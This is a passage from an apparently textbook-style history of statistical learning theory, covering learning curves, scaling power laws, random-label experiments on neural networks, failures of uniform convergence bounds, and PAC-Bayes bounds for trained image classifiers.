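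A class has an exponential rate exactly when it has no infinite Littlestone tree. Each node of a Littlestone tree is an input, its two branches are the two possible labels, and every finite path down from the root must agree with some hypothesis in the class. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite tree, because the interval that contains the threshold can always be halved again. With whole numbers, a positive label on the input 1,000 leaves at most 1,000 possible thresholds, so that branch soon ends. A similar tree, whose nodes hold more points at each successive level, separates classes with a 1/n rate from those with arbitrarily slow rates.

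VC dimension doesn't capture these distinctions. Bousquet and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are divided into groups of one point, two points, three points and so on. The class has a hypothesis for every subset of each group, positive on that subset and negative everywhere else. It shatters every group, so V is infinite and no learner meets the PAC criterion. But a single positive example identifies the group, which leaves finitely many hypotheses, so the error on each task then falls exponentially. The number of examples needed to reach a low error varies across tasks without limit.

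For the same reason, a learner that doesn't know q cannot work out from a universal rate how many examples it needs. The choice of learner also matters more than it does for VC bounds. On some classes that can be learned at an exponential rate, a learner that outputs an arbitrary interpolating hypothesis can be arbitrarily slow. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) found that learners of this kind have four possible rates, the extra one being log(n)/n.

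### Calculating the curve

Around 1990, statisticians and physicists tried to calculate the learning curve directly. Shun-ichi Amari proved in *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) that on noiseless two-class tasks the average entropic loss approaches d/n whatever the architecture, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of training examples. Entropic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the correct label.

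The reason is easiest to see for a learner that has a prior over hypotheses and picks one at random from those that fit the data. If p_n is the prior probability of all hypotheses that fit the first n examples, the chance of predicting the next example correctly is p_(n+1)/p_n, so the log loss is ln p_n − ln p_(n+1). These hypotheses typically fill a region whose width shrinks like 1/n in each of d directions, so p_n shrinks like n^(−d) and the loss is about d/n.

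The argument assumes that the class contains the target, that only one parameter setting is correct, and that the prior is spread smoothly around it. Amari (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, worked out how the rate changes when the assumptions do:

| Learner and labels | Error for large n |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, no noise, one correct setting | a/n |
| Deterministic, no noise, a whole region of correct settings | a/n² |
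| Deterministic, noisy labels | a/√n |
| Stochastic, noisy labels | c + a/n |

These results depend on the annealed approximation from physics, which replaces the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average. The approximation can give the wrong constant. Viering and Loog cite a two-dimensional case in which the exact curve is 2/(3n) but the approximation gives 1/n.

*Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, 1992) covers the usual case in practice, where no setting of the network's weights matches the truth exactly. When the number of training examples n is large, the average test loss is above the loss of the best network in the class by k/(2n), and the average training loss is below it by the same amount. The effective complexity k depends on how much the gradients of individual examples vary at the best setting of the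 weights, and on how sharply the loss curves there. *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion* (Amari and Murata, 1993) showed that k equals the number of parameters if the class contains the truth and the loss is entropic. In that case, a network with 1,000 weights and 50,000 training examples has an average gap of 0.02 between test and training loss.

All of this applies to large n, but the theorems don't specify how large n must be. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues trained small networks and found the 1/n law for large training sets, but for medium-sized ones the loss fell faster than 1/n.

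In 1994 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, used the symmetry between test and training loss to predict a classifier's error without training it on all the data. They modeled the test error as a + b/n^α and the training error as a − b/n^α, where n is the number of training examples. The average of the two errors is a, the value both approach as n grows. Their difference, plotted against n on logarithmic axes, is a straight line with slope −α. Suppose a classifier has a test error of 11% and a training error of 3% at 1,000 examples, and 9% and 5% at 4,000. The average is 7% both times, so a = 7%. The difference halves from 8 points to 4 when n quadruples, so α = 1/2. At 16,000 examples the difference should be 2 points and the test error 8%.

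Cortes and colleagues tried the method on a new version of LeNet, a network for reading handwritten digits. Training it on all 60,000 images would take three weeks. From three smaller runs, they predicted that its test error would be less than half that of the old version, and the full run agreed well with the prediction. In their experiments, α lay between 1/2 and 1 and was smaller where the final error was higher. They knew of no theory that explained this link.

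### Sudden drops

Some learning curves are not smooth. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996) showed this in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* by refining the finite-class bound. That bound treats every bad hypothesis as having error exactly ε, the hardest case to detect. The refinement instead groups hypotheses by their actual error. A group of Q hypotheses with error e adds Q(1 − e)^n to the bound on the probability of failure, so the contribution of a high-error group quickly becomes negligible as n grows, unless the group is very large.

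Their main example is the Ising perceptron, a linear classifier whose N weights are all +1 or −1, with inputs spread evenly in every direction. A hypothesis that differs from the target in j weights has error arccos(1 − 2j/N)/π, and there are C(N,j) such hypotheses. When N = 100, about 10^29 hypotheses differ in 50 weights and have an error of 50%. Only 100 differ in a single weight, and their error is 6.4%, the lowest of any hypothesis except the target. Adding up the groups for every j with δ = 0.05 shows that about 160 examples rule out every hypothesis but the target. The finite-class formula gives about 1,130 examples for the same result, which requires ε below 6.4%.

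For large N, the bound of Haussler and colleagues falls slowly to about 25% and then drops to zero at n = 1.448N. The VC and finite-class bounds reach zero error only when n is of order N^1.5. A sudden drop in an upper bound doesn't prove that the true curve drops too, but non-rigorous calculations from physics place such a drop at n = 1.245N, and exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights are consistent with this. The drop depends on the weights being discrete. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) shows that the same kind of analysis gives a smooth decline when the weights are real-valued. The drop also depends on a nearly perfect fit. In one variant of the task, the drop in the bound disappears once the best available hypothesis has an error above about 1.2%.

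Another of their examples shows how much the labels alone can change a curve. The inputs are N random bits, and the class contains conjunctions that require some of the bits to be 1. If the target labels every input positive, each example rules out about half of the bits that might still be required. For N = 1,000, 15 examples identify the target with probability above 95%, compared with about 1,400 from the finite-class bound. If the target instead labels every input negative, with the same class and inputs, the bound on the error falls only gradually, roughly as the inverse of the sample size.

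These results require knowing the distribution of inputs and counting the hypotheses at each level of error. This is feasible for an Ising perceptron, but nobody knows the distribution of inputs for spam or photographs.

### Power laws and intrinsic dimension

The evidence for large neural networks comes mostly from measurement. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured curves in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found power laws, in which error falls as n^(−α). According to Viering and Loog, α ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, depending mostly on the domain. These exponents are small, so halving the error takes about 7 times as much data at α = 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at α = 0.07. In these experiments, better models lowered the curve without changing its exponent, but this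 doesn't settle how far architecture can change a curve.

One explanation relies on intrinsic dimension, m, the number of independent directions in which a task's inputs vary. Photographs of one cup on a turntable under a dimmable lamp have m = 2, however many pixels they contain, because the angle and the brightness determine everything else. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Bahri and colleagues, starts from the fact that halving the distance between neighbouring training examples takes 2^m times as many examples. With n examples, the distance therefore shrinks like n^(−1/m). If a learner copies the value of the nearest training example, and the target changes smoothly, the learner's error shrinks at the same rate.

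If error falls as n^(−1/m), where n is the number of examples, halving it takes 2^m times as many examples. A learner with 1,000 examples would therefore need 4,000 if m = 2, but more than a billion if m = 20, since 2^20 is 1,048,576.

A learner that interpolates linearly between neighbouring examples makes better use of smoothness and does much better. Its error is proportional to the square of the spacing between examples, and its squared loss to the fourth power, so the squared loss falls as n^(−4/m). At m = 20, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data instead of a million times, and halving the squared loss takes 32 times as much. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the exponent 4/m for the number of parameters in a network when data are plentiful. Bahri and colleagues treat parameters and data alike. They also describe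 a second regime, close to the limit of infinite data or infinite width, in which the exponent is 1 whatever the dimension.

The dimension appears in the exponent because these learners assume little beyond smoothness, so they need examples near every new input. For a linear classifier, the VC bound grows only in proportion to m. If the target is linear, assuming linearity keeps the number of examples needed from growing exponentially with dimension.

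Sharma and Kaplan tested their formula by training one network to learn the outputs of another, random network, which let them vary m and measure the exponent separately. The measured exponents agreed with the formula. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. Others now use the formula to infer intrinsic dimension from the exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of about 0.54 for models of molecules and infers a low intrinsic dimension. With 4 in the numerator, the formula gives a dimension of about 7.4. Because this kind of inference assumes the theory is correct, it isn't evidence for the theory.

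Small exponents can also arise without geometry. Viering and Loog describe a 2021 model by Marcus Hutter with infinitely many separate inputs, in which the exponent depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose a learner only memorises, and the i-th most common input has a probability proportional to i^(−(1+β)). After n examples it has seen most inputs with a probability above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(1+β)). The total probability of the rest, and so the error, falls as n^(−β/(1+β)). Halving the error takes four times the data at β = 1 and about 2,000 times the data at β = 0.1.

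*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that research on human work, such as assembly, repair and debugging, had independently arrived at the same formula. It also describes a second way a power law can arise, in which the many parts of a task have exponential curves with different rates. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, the average curve is a power law. A measured exponent alone is therefore not enough to tell whether dimension, rare inputs or a mixture of rates produced it.

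Viering and Loog are also cautious about the power laws, because Hestness and colleagues tested no other formula and reported no measure of fit. The evidence from smaller learners is mixed. In one study of decision trees that they review, at least one simple formula fitted the curves well for 86 of 121 datasets. An exponential was the best fit for 64 of those datasets and a power law for 13. In another study, neural networks had exponential curves on two synthetic tasks with binary features and power-law curves on tasks with real-valued features. Similarly, the thresholds of Bousquet and colleagues have an exponential rate on whole numbers and a 1/n rate on the real line.

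Interest in such regularities is still growing. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list five lines of research that they think are leading to such a theory. One is the study of simple mathematical laws for large-scale quantities.

### When more data raise the error

The error can rise as n grows, although it falls in every formula so far. In the first known counterexample, from 1989, the error of a linear classifier fitted by least squares rises to a peak when the number of examples is close to the number of features, then falls again. Near that point the fit depends on quantities that the data determine very poorly. The peak is closely related to what researchers now call double descent in neural networks.

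In other cases the error rises and never recovers. Viering and Loog call this dipping. It can happen when the class doesn't contain the target and the learner minimises something other than the error the curve plots. A linear classifier that minimises a smooth substitute for zero-one loss may do well with a few examples and then settle on a worse line as data accumulate.

Data can also increase a learner's expected loss when its prior happens to give exactly the right prediction. Suppose a learner estimates the chance of heads for a fair coin, starting from a uniform prior. Before any toss, it predicts 1/2, the correct value, and its entropic loss is 0.693. After one toss, it predicts either 1/3 or 2/3, and its expected loss rises to 0.752. The loss returns to its starting value only in the limit of infinitely many tosses.

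In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how common such behaviour is outside constructed examples. They trained more than 20 standard learners on up to 265 tabular datasets, with 25 repetitions at each of many training-set sizes. On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, about 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, nearly twice the share in an earlier version of the database. In about 11% of the curves, error rose at some point as data increased. The other ill-behaved curves were only non-convex, meaning that the gains from extra data did not shrink steadily. A curve with a sudden drop can be non-convex even if it improves throughout.

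The problem was concentrated in a few learners. It affected 1.5% of curves for decision trees, 28% for small neural networks and 58% for support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel. Rescaling the features largely fixed the problem for the neural networks but helped few other learners. The figures for peaks and dips are less certain than the total. Only 4.4% of the curves had peaks, and the test allows up to 5% false alarms, so the peaks could be false alarms, although those of one linear method did occur where theory predicts, with about as many examples as features. Some of the 7% of curves that dipped might recover with more data than the tables contain. Yan and colleagues also left every learner at its default settings, so they don't know how many of these curves tuning would fix.

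Ill-behaved curves are a particular problem for the kind of extrapolation Cortes and colleagues proposed. When Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law, the typical squared error of the fit was more than ten times as large for curves that rose somewhere as for curves that did not. One way to guard against a rise is to keep the old hypothesis until a new one does significantly better on held-out data. Viering and Loog report a proof that any learner can be made monotone for zero-one loss, so that its curve does not rise. In experiments, however, learners using the held-out-data method sometimes improved more slowly than they did without it.

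## 2016 to 2024: why capacity bounds say little about neural networks

Neural networks that classify photographs often have more weights (adjustable parameters) than training examples, yet their test error falls as they are trained on more data. Capacity bounds don't account for this, because they are informative only when the examples far outnumber the VC dimension. One hope was that training reaches only a small part of a network's model class, so that its capacity in practice is much lower than the number of weights suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training standard networks on random labels.

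### Random labels and noise images

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on it by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from a few examples. They then replaced every training label with a random category and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

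| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Test accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still reached zero training error, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

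In other runs, Zhang and colleagues changed the images instead, either by randomly rearranging each image's pixels or by replacing the images with pure noise. The networks fitted these images too, and began to fit the noise sooner than randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

The experiments on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, used random labels but not noise images. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random training labels, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it had a test accuracy of 59.80%.

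Regularisation, the usual way to limit a class that is too rich, explains only part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, random cropping of the images and weight decay, which penalises large weights, together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, regularisation raised accuracy more, from 59.80% to 77.84%. But even with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of random labels. The exception was AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which failed to fit random labels with weight decay on.

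### What the bounds give for these networks

Training on random labels is nearly the same as the coin-toss procedure for estimating Rademacher complexity, Rad(H). The experiments used ten labels instead of two, but Zhang and colleagues expect a near-perfect fit with two as well. Such a fit would put Rad(H) close to its maximum of 1 and make the bound vacuous.

The VC bound is no more informative. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that the largest possible VC dimension of a network with W weights and L layers grows like W·L·log W at any practical depth. For a million weights and ten layers, that product is about 200 million with a base-2 logarithm, though the theorem does not specify the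 constant factor.

A construction by Zhang and colleagues gives a definite number for two layers. They show that 2n + d weights are enough to fit any labelling of any n distinct inputs with d features:

1. Choose d weights that turn each image into a single number, different for every image, and sort the images by that number.
2. Give each image its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below the image's number. The unit then outputs zero for every image earlier in the order.
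3. Set the n output weights one at a time. Each new weight corrects the output for the next image and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a network of this kind with a million weights can label any 498,464 images in every possible way. Its VC dimension V is at least that large. The VC proof compares the 50,000 training images with an imaginary second sample of the same size. The network can label all 100,000 images in every possible way, so the growth function is 2^100,000 and the upper bound on test error is 400%. Lowering the bound to 5% with δ = 0.05 would take at least 224 million images.

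The lower bound of Blumer and colleagues shows that no learner can guarantee 5% error for every target in this class with fewer than about 401,000 examples, so a better proof could not reduce the requirement below that number.

### Where the looseness comes from

The VC bound assumes the worst-case input distribution, whereas Rademacher complexity depends on the actual one. Rademacher complexity is still close to 1 for these networks, so the worst-case assumption about inputs explains little of the problem.

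The worst case over labels matters much more. The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 90% on random labels and 14% on true labels. A bound that depends only on the images, the model class and the training procedure has the same value in both runs, and that value must be about 90% or more for the bound to hold on the random labels. The argument also covers bounds based on uniform stability, which limits how much a learner's predictions can change when one training example is replaced, whatever the labels are.

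Using the labels isn't enough either, because the bounds cover every member of the class. The million-weight network can label all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images incorrectly, since the combined 60,000 images are far fewer than 498,464. A bound for every interpolating hypothesis in the class must hold for this one, even if gradient descent would never find it.

The theorems are still true. A network trained on random labels does have a test error of 90%, and a guarantee that covers random labels must allow for that. Photographs of dogs resemble one another in ways that help a network label new ones, but the bounds don't account for this structure. A vacuous bound allows any test error, so it doesn't predict that a network will fail.

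### Double descent

Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped curve that first falls as a class of functions grows, because the class can express more of the pattern, then rises because it also fits noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the curve has a second descent. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits by least squares on random features of the images, and chose the smallest weights when more than one set fitted perfectly. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every example, where the predictor was useless for classification. With more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum.

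The class only becomes richer after the peak, so capacity cannot explain the improvement. Belkin and colleagues attribute it to smoothness. A larger class contains more interpolating hypotheses, and some are smoother than any in the smaller class. In an example with ten data points, increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the rescaled length of the weight vector from about 695 to 159. They argue that a preference for smooth functions suits many real tasks, and that a class's capacity does not necessarily reflect how well its predictors match the inductive bias a task needs.

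However, small weights are an imperfect predictor of low test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly using a method that picks the smallest-norm solution, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error halved even though the norm rose from 220 to 390.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

After 2016, many researchers tried to base bounds on properties of the trained network instead of the size of the whole class. Typical bounds used the distance between the final weights and their random starting values, or the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. A network that fits real labels with small norms and a large margin would then get a better guarantee than one that had memorised noise.

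Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how two such bounds change with n, the number of training examples. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every example, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.43). But the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Although the bounds divide by √n, they still grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Quadrupling the data therefore reduced test error by about 45% but multiplied the bounds by more than 2.5.

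The effect depends on the training settings. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, where each update uses many examples. But even the old bounds based on counting parameters shrink as data accumulate, so the newer bounds introduced a fault that the old ones didn't have.

### A case where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence, the requirement that training and test error be close for every member of a class at once. They constructed a task on which a learner generalises almost perfectly, but uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound however much one shrinks the class.

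Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. D is much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero. One gradient step changes its signal weights to 2nu and its noise weights to the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by that example's label.

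For a new example, the signal contributes 2nu·2yu = 4y to the output. The noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when D = 1,000n. The output therefore has the wrong sign for fewer than one new example in 20,000. For a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32y and brings the output to about 36y. If we reverse the sign of the example's noise part, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, which has the wrong sign.

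Reversing the noise in every training example thus produces a mirrored dataset that the classifier misclassifies completely. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, the mirrored dataset is as probable as the original.

A uniform convergence bound may ignore a share δ of all possible training sets, but it must ignore the same ones for every hypothesis. Nagarajan and Kolter consider only the classifiers that the learner produces from the remaining training sets, all with test error of at most some tiny ε. If δ is at most 1/4, a random training set and its mirror image both remain with probability at least 1/2, so there is at least one such pair. The classifier trained on the first set of this pair has test error of at most ε but misclassifies every example in the mirror image. A two-sided bound must cover the difference between these two errors, which is at least 1 − ε.

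They found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified all of them, even after training on about 60,000 points. Its decision boundary was roughly right in most places but bulged around the training points. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities, which hurt uniform convergence but hardly affect test error.

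### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

In the linear example, the error on the mirrored data is far *above* the test error. This gap is harmless, because a guarantee only needs to rule out test error far above training error. Such a one-sided bound holds trivially on Nagarajan and Kolter's class, where every test error is at most ε, but it is difficult to prove one without already knowing the test errors. They acknowledge that their result doesn't cover purely one-sided bounds, but they consider it hard to convert existing methods into that form.

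Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned hypothesis. If h is the learned hypothesis and Q is the substitute, then the generalisation gap of h is the sum of three terms:

(test error of h − test error of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h).

Q may fit the training data less well than h, as long as it belongs to a class in which uniform convergence holds. In linear regression, for example, Q can be the predictor the same method would have learned from noiseless labels. For a task modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, Negrea and colleagues built Q by retraining on partly redrawn data, and obtained useful bounds on the test error of h. Uniform convergence bounds only the middle term, and the other two need separate arguments.

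Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead compare training and test error only for hypotheses that fit the training data perfectly. The mirrored dataset then causes no trouble, since the classifier that fails on it does not interpolate it. The restriction is an old one, and the VC bound of Blumer and colleagues already used it for noiseless tasks. Koehler and colleagues proved that it also works with noisy labels in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every interpolating weight vector of length at most B has a squared test loss of at most

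(1 + γ)·B²·E‖x‖²/n,

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input and γ shrinks as n grows. If the inputs vary slightly in a very large number of directions, the shortest interpolating vector is short enough for this bound to approach the variance of the label noise, which no predictor can beat.

So uniform convergence can explain why a model that fits noise perfectly still predicts well, at least in this setting. The proof requires Gaussian inputs, and nobody has shown a comparably tight result for deep networks on photographs.

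### Testing forty measures

A bound can be too loose to give a useful estimate of error and still rank networks correctly by how well they generalize. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 complexity measures rank networks, using over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set of 2,187 networks covered every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss so that differences in fit would not decide the ranking.

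For each measure they computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks all networks in the order of their generalisation gaps and −1 if it reverses the order. A high τ can mislead, since using network depth alone as the measure would give a τ of 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results over the seven settings.

| Measure | Overall τ | Average over single settings |
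|---|---|---|
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

VC dimension ranked networks in the wrong direction because deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps. The spectral bound did even worse, putting about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. The best measures were based on sharpness, meaning how little the weights need to change before training error rises noticeably. On the score averaged over single settings, the best of these did slightly better than an estimate of the true gap with a random error of about two percentage points. But it still put about a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order.

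Averages also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from this study across many separate experimental conditions. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one condition. A few were fairly reliable in 90% of conditions on one of the two datasets, which contains house numbers, but none was robust across both.

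### Limits on any bound

A generalization bound that depends only on the training set, the learned hypothesis and the model class cannot be tight for every learner and every task when the number of training examples, n, is at most half the VC dimension. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*.

The million-weight network, for example, can label some set of 498,464 images in every possible way. Suppose each image is equally likely to occur, and a learner sees 50,000 of them and outputs a hypothesis h that fits all their labels. If the learner favours h and h happens to be the true labelling, the test error is zero. If the learner instead picked h arbitrarily from all the hypotheses that fit, h is wrong on about half of the unseen images, and the test error is about 45%. The training set and h are the same in both cases,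 so the bound has the same value and must be wrong by at least 22 percentage points in one of them. More generally, such an estimate is off by at least about 1/8 on roughly half of the combinations of learner and task that Gastpar and colleagues consider.

When a bound also uses full knowledge of the learning algorithm, they prove that it cannot be tight on all tasks if the algorithm learns some targets well. Their example is parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity has a test error of either 0 or 50%. With fewer examples than input bits, a learner that favours some parities can find one that fits the data even when the true parity is different. For such learners, any estimate of test error from the training data is off by at least 25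 percentage points with a probability of at least 14%.

Like the no-free-lunch theorem, these results treat all labellings as equally likely, so the same criticism applies. They leave open whether a bound could be tight on photographs, or on any other restricted family of tasks. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that one can dispute whether their definitions fit real networks, or whether tightness everywhere matters. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound specify the distributions on which it is tight, or make suitable assumptions about the algorithm.

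Despite the theorems, researchers can still measure test error directly. With 10,000 held-out images, the estimate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence, but it does not explain why the network generalises.

### Disagreement over what the experiments ended

Some retrospectives from 2026 describe the random-label experiments as the effective end of classical deep-learning theory, and Nagarajan and Kolter's paper as the final blow. Here "theory" means only the attempt to explain trained networks by extending the bounds of statistical learning theory. The retrospectives include the caveat that no single paper ends a field. Their strongest evidence is that, years later, no such bound explains the accuracy of ordinary networks in practice.

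The case against capacity bounds looks less final in light of work since 2016. In a survey of later work added to their republished paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues list extensive efforts to tighten the bounds and new research on the preferences built into training algorithms. They also judge that a full mathematical account remains out of reach. The replies to Nagarajan and Kolter show that uniform convergence can still explain interpolation in some settings, though not yet in deep networks.

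Other critics question how surprising this was. Some had long thought capacity bounds useless in practice, and knew from Bayesian statistics that a model with more parameters than data points can generalise if its prior favours suitable hypotheses. A related objection is that PAC-Bayes theory, which dates from the 1990s, already covers networks able to memorise random labels. Its bounds depend on the hypothesis that training finds and on how probable that hypothesis was under a prior.

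## 2017 to 2026: bounds that depend on the hypothesis learned

In 2017, researchers used PAC-Bayes theory to derive the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with far more weights than training examples. PAC-Bayes bounds, like some simpler bounds, give each hypothesis its own guarantee instead of one for the whole class.

### A separate allowance for each hypothesis

The finite-class argument divides δ, the permitted probability of failure, equally among all hypotheses, but the shares can be unequal. Let P be a prior, a set of probabilities P(h), adding up to at most 1, that we assign to hypotheses in advance. The argument then has three steps.

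1. For one fixed hypothesis h, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that test error exceeds training error by more than t to e^(−2nt²).
2. Give h the share δ·P(h), and choose t so that e^(−2nt²) equals that share.
3. The shares add up to at most δ. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

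This is called the countable-hypothesis bound because it also covers infinite classes whose members can be listed one by one. If P is uniform over a finite class, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|. For a hypothesis with zero training error, the same weighting bounds the test error by (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

With these bounds, a huge class does not in itself increase the number of examples needed. For the mail filter, 250 messages were enough to choose among 3.5 billion conjunctions, while the class of all Boolean functions required 7.3 million. The designer could instead allow every Boolean function but divide half of the prior equally among the conjunctions and spread the other half over the remaining functions. Each conjunction would then be half as probable as before, which adds ln 2/ε, or 7 messages, to the number required. If the learner finds a conjunction that fits, 257 messages are enough,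 even though the class contains every Boolean function.

The bound holds even if the prior is wrong, though a poor choice makes it loose. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that one can evaluate the bound with any prior, including one the learner never used. However, the prior must not depend on the training data. Otherwise we could give the learned hypothesis a probability of 1, and the bound's complexity penalty would be zero.

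File size provides a convenient prior. If no description of a hypothesis is the beginning of another, we can give a hypothesis with a b-bit description the probability 2^(−b), and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Then ln(1/P(h)) is b·ln 2. (Ordinary files also need a record of their length, which adds about 2·ln b.)

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network compressed to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, has ln(1/P(h)) = 5,545 and ln(1/δ) = 3. Its generalisation gap is therefore at most √(5,548/100,000) = 0.236, about 24 percentage points. If its training error is zero, the second formula limits its test error to 11%. A million weights stored as raw 32-bit numbers take up 32 million bits, for which the first formula gives a vacuous bound of 1,489 points. The bound reaches 100 points at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

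A network that fits random labels does not meet that limit. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and almost no such list has a noticeably shorter description. A network that reproduces the labels is a description of them, so it can't be much smaller, and its bound is about 107%. The same architecture can therefore have a useful bound when trained on true labels and a vacuous one when trained on random labels, which is not possible with a bound for the whole class.

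### From single hypotheses to distributions

Network weights are real numbers, and a smooth prior gives any exact setting of them a probability of zero, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1998 and 1999, solve this by replacing the learned hypothesis with a distribution Q over hypotheses. In the form that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) give in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

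average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2)/(2n − 1)),

where both averages are over hypotheses drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws, and it measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If Q contains a single hypothesis, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as before. If 2^1,000 equally probable hypotheses fit the data equally well, spreading Q evenly over them saves 1,000 bits. A network therefore gets a better bound if many settings of the weights near the trained one work almost as well.

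### Bounds for image classifiers

Earlier researchers had applied this idea to networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended it to networks with up to 2.4 million weights. They trained the networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Then they replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution and adjusted all the means and variances by gradient descent to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

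| Network | Weights | KL(Q‖P) | Test error of the randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
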